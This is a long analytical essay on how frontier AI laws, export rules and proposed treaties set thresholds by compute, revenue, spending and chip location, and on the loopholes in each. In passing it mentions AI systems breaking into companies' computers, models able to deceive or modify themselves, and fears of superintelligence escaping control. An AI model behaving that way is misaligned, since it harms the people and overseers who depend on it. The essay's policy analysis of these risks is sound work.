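Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), focuses more on spending. Its text of 22 July 2026 defines "AI-related development expenditures" as money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however a company accounts for it. It also refers to a "very large frontier developer", which presumably means one whose spending exceeds some amount.

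In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require companies to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The negotiators had published no text, so the bill's exemptions were unknown, including whether a company could keep using a blocked model internally.

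Anthropic, a frontier developer, published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. It would cover a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of the states', so the framework would rely mainly on the revenue and spending tests to exclude small firms. The revenue test counts only AI revenue, whereas the states count all revenue, so a supermarket group with an AI laboratory would not be covered until its AI revenue or AI research spending reached those amounts. The framework has no legal force and is separate from the waiting period between models that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November.

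### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the trigger for regulation should be a property of the company rather than its models. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

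Their case against compute triggers starts with OpenAI's o1, a model built for long reasoning and released in the same month as Newsom's veto. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A developer could also run dozens of such small models together on one task, and a threshold based on each model's training compute would not cover the combined system.

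Training compute has also become harder to define. Pre-training once took about 99 percent of it, but by 2025 observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 percent and rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work it has to repeat after a run fails, or an experimental technique that brings no improvement. The answers can determine whether a law applies. If a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP fails and the developer repeats 2 × 10^25 of it, the total exceeds the American threshold only if the repeated work counts. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer the lower count.

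A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this, but it would reward developers for not looking for such capabilities. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign rival build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose risk depends on their daily conduct, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products change little after leaving the factory. A rule for companies also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

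These are good reasons to put duties on the company as a whole, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger, because spending is also hard to count. If a company buys $2 billion of chips and uses 40 percent of their time for research, its research spending is $800 million by one method, but only $160 million this year if it spreads the cost over five years. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which disregards accounting treatment, seems designed to prevent the lower figure. Still, auditors check company accounts every year, while nobody outside the developer routinely checks a compute figure.

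Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer could divide its research among several companies to keep each under $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking. They add that there are so few frontier developers that a sham would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for looser partnerships. If a cloud company supplies cheap chips to an independent laboratory in return for shares, the laboratory's recorded spending understates its resources.

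The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, which a high spending threshold would never cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They say that the leading firms would need special rules anyway, and that society would have to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

### Three invented firms

Three hypothetical firms show how much depends on the choice of test:

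- The rich lab has $2 billion in AI revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research, but it relies on long reasoning and its largest model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The low-revenue lab has investors but few customers. It earns $20 million, spends $700 million on research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The subsidiary earns $10 million, spends $400 million on research and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its parent group has $80 billion in revenue, and a sister company spends another $700 million on AI research.

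| Firm | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich lab | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Low-revenue lab | Basic duties, no fines | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Subsidiary | All duties | Depends on whether the $50 million floor counts affiliates | Depends on whether it counts affiliates | Covered only if a regulator combines the companies |

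The example of the rich lab supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The lab may have some of the most capable systems in the world, yet the three state laws impose no requirements on it until it starts a larger training run.

The revenue test does not cover the low-revenue lab, even though that lab trained the largest model of the three. Revenue is an especially poor test here because it measures commercial success, and a lab can train a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. Spending is a better test because training a frontier model always costs money. At the price assumed earlier, this lab's training run alone would cost about $420 million. With its other spending, the lab would meet a $500 million threshold but not a $1 billion one.

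The result for the subsidiary depends almost entirely on the aggregation rule. The states' rule works well because it is explicit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers to "an individual or entity" and leaves the rest to general legal doctrines. One omission in the federal draft could change the result. If the $50 million floor counted only the subsidiary's own sales, the company would not be a frontier developer, and a rule that adds up the group's revenue for the higher tier would never apply.

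When a law joins its conditions with "and", each condition exempts the firms that fail it. A rule that covered any company above either 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in research spending would cover the rich lab, the low-revenue lab and the subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such either-or triggers as a possibility. Under such a rule, though, the FLOP test would gradually bring in smaller companies, which the revenue tests were meant to prevent.

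### Do firms stay just below a threshold?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just under a compute threshold. The best evidence on such behaviour comes from French labour law. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) covers a period when a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for collective redundancies.

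The three economists used data on all firms from 1995 to 2007. Their model assumes that better managers run larger firms, so without the rule the number of firms would fall steadily as size increases. With the rule, some firms that would have grown a little past 50 employees stop at 49, which produces a bulge just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Firms far above the threshold still grow, but they employ somewhat fewer people than they otherwise would because each worker costs more. The economists used the size of these distortions to infer how costly the rules are.

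They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. So a fairly small burden was enough to change how large many firms chose to be.

The finding applies best to training compute. A developer can plan a run of 0.98 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.02 × 10^26 and get practically the same model, much as a French firm can decline to hire its fiftieth worker. The finding applies poorly to revenue, because a developer earning $490 million would have to turn customers away to stay under $500 million, and would lose far more than a risk framework and an annual audit would cost. Successful AI companies also grow so fast that few would stay near the threshold for long. Research spending is somewhere in between, since a company can delay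 a purchase until January or describe some of its research as customer support.

The French percentages come from a very large number of firms, most of them small, under rules that raised the cost of every worker, so they don't measure the cost of AI regulation. No one could currently repeat the study on AI developers, because there are too few of them and most keep their training compute secret.

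## The 2025 American rule on where companies could place AI chips

The European and state laws do not limit how many chips a developer can own or where it can put them. An American export rule would have restricted where companies could put them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in the last days of the Biden administration, set quotas of AI chips for most countries and required approved American companies to keep a fixed fraction of their chips in the United States. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal before companies had to comply. It is still one of very few official texts that set numerical limits on how a single company may distribute its compute.

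The rule was meant to keep advanced chips and models away from China and to preserve the American lead in AI. It did not aim to limit the power of any one company, and it set no maximum on a company's worldwide compute. The company limits were fractions of the company's own compute, so they were not share caps. They were closer to an allocation limit, but they divided compute by location instead of by kind of work.

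### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's rating, and some slower chips with high performance per unit of chip area.

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could generally import chips for use there without a licence, once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Officials would normally refuse a licence for the least favoured group, which was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country was in a middle group, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Saudi Arabia.

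Each country in the middle group, whether as large as India or as small as Malta, had the same default quota of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, converts this to 49,901 H100s. Officials would normally approve licences until the quota was full and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its country's quota by giving security assurances to Washington.

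The quota did not count chips exported before 2025 or chips in factories and warehouses on their way to customers elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the quota also excluded chips below the performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20.

Harithas points out that the quota would have covered fewer chips with each generation, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total amount of computing would have stayed the same, since each faster chip uses up more TPP. But any fixed ceiling falls further behind the frontier each year when the leaders keep growing.

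### The limits on approved companies

A company that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries could apply for approved status. Companies based in the favoured group could seek universal status, a single authorisation to build anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return they had to meet security requirements, report the chips at each facility every six months, and keep within limits on where they placed their chips. The table shows these limits for an American company with one million H100-equivalents.

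| Location | Limit | Number of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could not, for instance, place its whole foreign allowance in the United Arab Emirates. It would need at least four middle-group countries to use all 250,000 chips, because three could hold only 210,000. If it placed all 250,000 there, it could put at most another 250,000 in allied countries. A French company of the same size would have had the 25 and 7 percent limits but would not have had to keep half its chips at home.

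Each company's allowance would have grown with its total number of chips. A company at its limit of 70,000 chips in the Emirates could have added another there only by adding about 13 elsewhere. A rival with 100,000 chips in total could have placed only 7,000 there, too few for a large cluster. Limits set as a fraction of a company's total favour companies that are already big, which would be a serious drawback in a rule meant to reduce concentration.

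National status, by contrast, covered one country at a time and set an absolute ceiling for each company there. The ceiling rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 4.27 billion at the end of 2026 (about 270,000) and 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). Officials chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Chips installed under national status did not count towards the country's quota, and several companies could each hold this status, so the country as a whole had no firm ceiling.

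National status was open to companies from almost anywhere, and the percentage limits applied only to universal status. A French cloud company that wanted 200,000 chips in India at the end of 2026 could apparently have avoided the 7 percent limit by seeking national status there. It would have needed a separate application for each country and might have faced tougher conditions.

The fractions might have had little effect at first. Harithas cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the favoured group as a whole. These totals cover all companies, so an individual company could have been much closer to a limit. The fractions would have mattered more later if cheap power and subsidies had drawn new data centres to the Gulf or South-East Asia.

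### Who counted as the holder

The fractions applied to chips owned by a company and by "all its subsidiary and parent entities", so a cloud company could not get around the 7 percent limit by putting its chips in the name of a local subsidiary. This phrase does not mention sister companies, although another part of the rule includes "other subsidiaries of the same parent". A regulator would probably have counted sister companies through the parent, but the rule should have been clear about them.

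The rule attributed rented chips to their owner, so a frontier developer that rented everything from cloud companies would have had no counted compute of its own, however much it used. This suited an export rule, which is about where hardware goes. A cap on the power of AI developers would also need to count the compute they use, or it would mostly limit the cloud companies they rent from.

Under the rule, an approved company needed permission to train a closed model above 10^26 operations in a middle-group country, or to rent out chips for such training to a company based outside the favoured group. The rule did not restrict renting out chips for inference or selling access to finished models over the internet. Models with published weights (their trained parameters) were exempt from the controls on exporting weights. Harithas expected this exemption to push middle-group countries towards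 open models, where Chinese developers were strong.

Eligibility also depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered. A Paris subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception for allied countries, because its ultimate parent was outside the favoured group. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would normally have been refused, just like its parent. Otherwise, a company could have qualified for better treatment by registering an office in a more favoured country.

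### The exemption for small orders

A buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that these chips did not count toward the national quota. The stated reason was that such quantities are far too small to train the most advanced models, so universities and ordinary businesses could buy what they needed. The seller had to get a signed statement that the buyer was within its limit and send it to the government within 30 days of the shipment.

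Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule but asked for a lower limit on small orders. It valued an order at the existing limit at about $40 million and warned of smuggling. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* describes the danger as a buyer making several purchases just below the limit. A single honest buyer could not have exceeded the limit this way, because it covered all the buyer's purchases from all sellers in a calendar year.

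The exemption allowed each company only a small amount but set no limit for the country as a whole, so several unrelated companies could together have imported more than the country's three-year quota. Ten companies that used the full exemption in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have imported 807 million TPP, against a quota of 790 million. Thirty companies could have exceeded the quota in one year.

The drafters had foreseen part of this problem and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so ten subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, without distributors, and the exemption did not allow resale within the country. Companies with a parent in China could not use the exemption.

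These provisions would have stopped a corporate group that disclosed its ownership, but not one that hid it. Anthropic reported that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, and a shell whose owner on paper is a local businessman has no Chinese parent to declare. The small-order exemption contained no test for buyers acting in concert. The rule used such a test when it required approved companies to report Chinese stakes in them, and one more sentence could have extended it to the exemption, though the government would still have had to find out who was behind each buyer.

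The exemption also contained an exception for chips that an owner based in the favoured group bought for another company to operate. The owner could count these chips against the operator's allowance instead of its own. On that wording, an American cloud company with ten separate operators abroad could have bought ten allowances' worth of chips.

### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia attacked the rule when it came out, arguing that it would control hardware already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that it would hand markets to foreign competitors. Harithas considered this unlikely in the short term, because Huawei was one or two generations behind in performance and manufacturing, but saw a longer-term risk that countries in the middle group would gradually build an alternative to American technology.

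Allies objected to being in the middle group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were in the favoured group, and the European Commission replied that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states were left out despite their support for American security policy. Defenders of the rule answered that few of the excluded countries had much AI capacity. Harithas disagreed, arguing that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed, and that Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

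According to the rule, companies in these countries could still develop any model short of the frontier and use the best American models over the internet. Anthropic added that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build data centres at full speed both in the United States and abroad. It also proposed letting countries with good security move into a less restricted group. As an American developer with Chinese competitors, Anthropic stood to gain from keeping scarce chips in American data centres, though its point about scarcity was sound.

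The dispute over the rule involved the executive branch, Congress and industry, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the bureau would not enforce the rule while it completed the rescission and wrote a replacement.

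At least part of the 2025 rule apparently remained in the regulations after the policy was abandoned, because when the bureau changed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it amended a paragraph whose number and heading came from that rule. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the Commerce Department has since denied that it would return to the old approach, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". An analysis from Fudan University describes a later American proposal that would probably require prior government approval for projects with more than 1,000 chips. Counting chips by project would make it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing one data centre among several buyers.

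The 2025 rule was withdrawn before companies had to comply or file their first reports on chip locations, so it is impossible to know whether cloud companies would have moved data centres, switched to national status or found gaps in the definition of ownership. The rule shows that officials can write a workable limit on one company's compute, with a unit, a definition of the holder and a reporting date. Its withdrawal is weak evidence about whether such limits are politically possible, because the allies objected mainly to the national quotas and a new administration was replacing its predecessor's policy.

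### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Other American chip controls did take effect, and Nvidia's response shows how a company can adapt to a technical limit. The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which was just as fast at arithmetic but had a link of only 400 gigabytes a second. It later took the same approach with the H800.

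In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test, so a performance of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added tests of performance density (performance divided by chip area). Without them, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips in place of one large one. A lower tier of controls for China and some other countries began at a performance of 2,400.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368. It was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had faster memory, which made it useful for inference. According to Anthropic's comment, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, worth $12 billion, to China in 2024 and had orders for another 1.3 million before the Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025.

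The French firms that stopped at 49 employees behaved the same way, but a chip designer has more freedom because it can reduce the one feature that a rule measures and keep or improve the others. The 2022 test was especially easy to avoid because it covered only chips that exceeded both numbers, so lowering either one was enough. If a limit covered only training compute, AI developers could likewise shift work to inference.

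### The volume limit on H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the approach to China again, replacing the usual refusal of license applications with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. A chip qualifies only if its processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the feature that had made the H20 attractive, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

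The rule also caps the total processing performance of each product exported to China and Macau at half of what has been shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's first commercial shipment. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau, and the limit rises as the seller ships more to American customers.

Each product has its own limit, so sales of one chip do not reduce the allowance for another. The rule limits China's supply but not how much of it any one Chinese company may buy, so a single developer could in principle take the whole 500,000.

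To get a licence, a seller within the limit must also show that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Officials can still refuse a seller that meets these conditions. The usual refusal still applies to Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) called it uncertain at the time whether China would accept the chips. If the Chinese government discourages companies from buying them, sales could stay far below half the American volume and the limit would have no effect.

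## Proposals for an absolute ceiling on training compute

The rules described so far restrict where companies may put chips and impose requirements once a model is large, but none limits how large a model can be. Some researchers and legislators want such a limit, mainly because they fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so governments must act before a company trains one.

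In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a model can do, but settle for limiting training compute because developers can estimate it in advance. They argue that test results would come too late, because once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments also have to control inference, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

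### The proposed numbers

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that each country impose its own cap, backed by an international agreement. He describes a third plan, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, as more centralised than his own.

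| Proposal | Ceiling | Where reporting or monitoring starts | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total for any model, and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Above every model that existed in 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for training, and 10^23 for further training of older models | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | Slightly below strong models of August 2025, as a margin for better algorithms |
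| *A Narrow Path*, as Aguirre describes it | No frontier development outside a single international body | Categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions | Strong international institutions would oversee all frontier work |

Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, a developer would spend about $1.4 billion to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and about $1.4 million to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24. The treaty's ceiling would therefore stop many start-ups and some universities as well as the frontier developers.

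The proposed ceilings differ because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute cap is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would address that danger through licensing and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. Scher and colleagues rely much more heavily on the ceiling. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they consider setting the ceiling too high far worse than setting it too low.

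Aguirre's second limit is on computing speed, to address the shift from training to inference. He sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, which matches the cluster size in Biden's executive order. The limit applies to an AI system, which may consist of several connected models, so a regulator would have to decide which copies belong together. A thousand agents working on one project look like a single system, unlike a thousand customers' separate chats. Neither limit restricts how many systems one company may own, so a company could comply with both and still hold most of the world's compute.

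### Adding up a chain of models

Developers often build a new model by training an older one further. If a ceiling applied to each training run separately, a company could reach any total in steps. Aguirre would cap the total compute that goes into a model's output, which implies counting the earlier models too. If C0 is the compute for a base model, and C1 and C2 are what the company adds to make two successors in turn, the second successor's total is

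T = C0 + C1 + C2.

Suppose the base model takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the first successor another 3 × 10^26 and the second another 2 × 10^26. The three models have cumulative totals of 6, 9 and 11 × 10^26 FLOP. The last exceeds the ceiling of 10^27, although its own training used the least compute of the three. The company could lawfully have added up to 10^26 FLOP at that step, or added the full 2 × 10^26 to the base model instead, for a total of 8 × 10^26. Cumulative counting thus limits the total compute used across a series of successive models, but not how many separate successors a company can train from one base model.

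Distillation is harder to count. A company could train a fresh model on answers written by the first successor, using 10^25 FLOP to produce the answers and 10^26 to train on them. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the rule counts only that work, but just over 10^27, making the model illegal, if the rule also counts the compute that went into the first successor. The stricter rule would close an obvious gap, but it would be very hard to apply to text gathered from the internet, because a lot of that text now comes from AI models and nobody can trace which ones.

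Aguirre wants a standards body to settle such questions in a detailed technical standard. He finds that existing guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are less precise and leave more compute out of the count.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits individual training runs, and its definitions contain no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and then train it further in two runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would be within its limit, but the total would be 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could prevent this, since any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Nobody checks runs below that level, so the treaty would need an explicit rule against dividing a large run into small ones.

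The draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to shorter, less precise numbers.

### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

Better algorithms loosen a fixed ceiling a little more each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r every year, a ceiling of C after t years allows what would have taken

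C × r^t

at the start. With a threefold annual fall, 10^25 FLOP after four years does the work of 10^25 × 3^4, or about 8 × 10^26 today. The ceiling of 10^24 in the draft treaty would allow the equivalent of Aguirre's 10^27 after a little over six years.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold annual rate, the low end of Barnett's range, from a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors. At the high end, 60 times a year, the same 81-fold loosening would take about 13 months. Aguirre cites an older finding of 2.5 times a year for image recognition, and says a compute limit would not be useful for very long if that rate held for the most capable systems. A low ceiling such as 10^24 may loosen more slowly than these rates imply, since small training runs seem to gain less from new algorithms.

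Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Ho and co-authors estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A regulator who lowers the ceiling once a year based on past trends would respond too late to the next invention of that size.

As algorithms improve, the obvious way to keep a compute ceiling effective is to lower it. Aguirre makes his caps "adjustable as appropriate" and expects that they may have to become tighter, but gives no formula or timetable. Under the draft treaty, a technical body proposes changes, and the United States and China can each veto them. If delay would endanger security, the body's director-general can lower the ceiling immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Either government could therefore block any lasting reduction. If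 the ceiling instead fell on a schedule that only both countries together could stop, a country that wanted larger models would need the other's agreement.

Lowering the ceiling also has a practical limit. To offset four years of threefold annual progress, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in about three weeks at 40 percent of their peak speed. After a few more years, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

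For this reason, their treaty would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but point out that a limit on compute alone would let AI keep improving through algorithms. The research restrictions would be hard to enforce, since a new algorithm can fit on a few pages and a researcher can test some ideas on a handful of chips. They answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that governments could rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

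### Finding the chips

A ceiling on FLOP works only if someone can detect a run that exceeds it. Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. An authority could permit a chip to do a set amount of computing before it needs new permission, or allow it to connect only to listed chips, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also check a chip's location by timing signed messages exchanged with it, because no reply can travel faster than light. Because few firms make advanced chips, he expects a handful of large companies could do most of the work.

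Scher and colleagues doubt that controls on new chips are enough, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their treaty would give governments 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips would count as one cluster, whoever owns them, if they share a site, have a fast enough link between them or work together on one job. The treaty would also forbid splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

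The 16-chip limit protects the main ceiling well, because the largest permitted unmonitored cluster, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. It is much less effective at protecting the limit on further training of older models, because the same cluster could exceed 10^23 FLOP in about six months. A small group with a powerful open model could therefore break that limit without owning an illegal number of chips.

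### Exemptions for existing models and narrow systems

Aguirre set his ceiling above every existing model, so he needed no exemption for older ones. The draft treaty needs one because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Many had published the weights, so people could keep using those models regardless of any treaty. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running these models but limit any further training to 10^23 FLOP. The exemption would protect the companies that were ahead when the ceiling began, for as long as it lasted. A company could keep a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, while a new competitor could train only up to 10^24.

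The exemption would also be dangerous if the older models were already too capable. Scher and his co-authors want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because a model with that ability could find better algorithms even if nobody trained a larger one. That condition seemed more likely to be met in 2025 than it does now. The longer governments wait, the more the treaty would have to restrict the use of existing models, which its drafters hoped to avoid.

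Narrow systems, which do one kind of task, are more natural candidates for an exemption. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The United States and China could each veto any exception. Inspectors would see the training code and data, so they could check whether a supposed driving model was also learning to write software.

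Aguirre's compute caps have no exception for narrow systems. His liability rules do treat them more leniently, because he thinks the worst risks come from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. But he would put an expert virology model in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and could not act by itself. This qualification is useful, because MegaSyn, which produced toxic molecules, was also a narrow system.

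### Should an official project be exempt?

*A Narrow Path* would reserve frontier development for one international body. The first argument for this exemption is that a joint project would end the race between companies and between countries, in which each developer has a reason to cut corners if it expects a rival to get there first. Governments might also be more willing to accept a ceiling if they shared in the project's results, and safety researchers would have advanced models to study. Inspectors would find one large project easier to watch than a dozen. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

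Scher and colleagues object that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a mistake by an international body's staff would be as deadly as a mistake by a company's. Aguirre makes the related point that once an organisation has spent a great deal to develop any advanced system, it comes under enormous pressure to use it, and others may steal it.

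A joint project would also concentrate power. Scher and his co-authors warn that, on the current course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Moving the work to an official body would change who those people are and might put them under public oversight, but the body would have no competitor because the general ceiling would keep all other developers behind.

The case for the exemption depends on the reason for the ceiling. Exempting a slow, well-supervised project makes sense if the main fear is a careless race, but it leaves the central danger in place if the fear is that no one can control the result. Even Scher and his co-authors do not rule out such a project permanently. They list a globally monitored project, along with years of success in safety research, among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. A treaty could also give an official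 project a higher ceiling, rather than no ceiling, and raise it only after agreed safety tests.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt large training runs. In its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited recent cases of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers and developers' earlier promises to stop if their models became too capable for their safeguards.

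According to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains and systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains or could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models might well have met that definition. The later wording is narrower but does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or of the best expert, which could determine whether a model is legal.

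Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill was aimed at AI that builds better versions of itself without human input. The list covers much more than that. Many existing chatbots can deceive people, and on Roll Call's description, a small chemistry model could be banned however little compute it took to train.

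The temporary halt would apply to work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is almost exactly the European threshold, but a developer that reached it would have to stop work. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems, so the figure would change from a ceiling into a licensing threshold. The pause has no fixed end date in this account, so a president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing staff quickly and issuing weak rules.

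The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for research, the armed forces, existing models or an official project. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the ban covers a federal project could be disputed unless the law addressed it directly. The pause would not cover smaller systems, and Casar said that it would not stop all AI. Existing models could be shut down too, because the department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, changed or made inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

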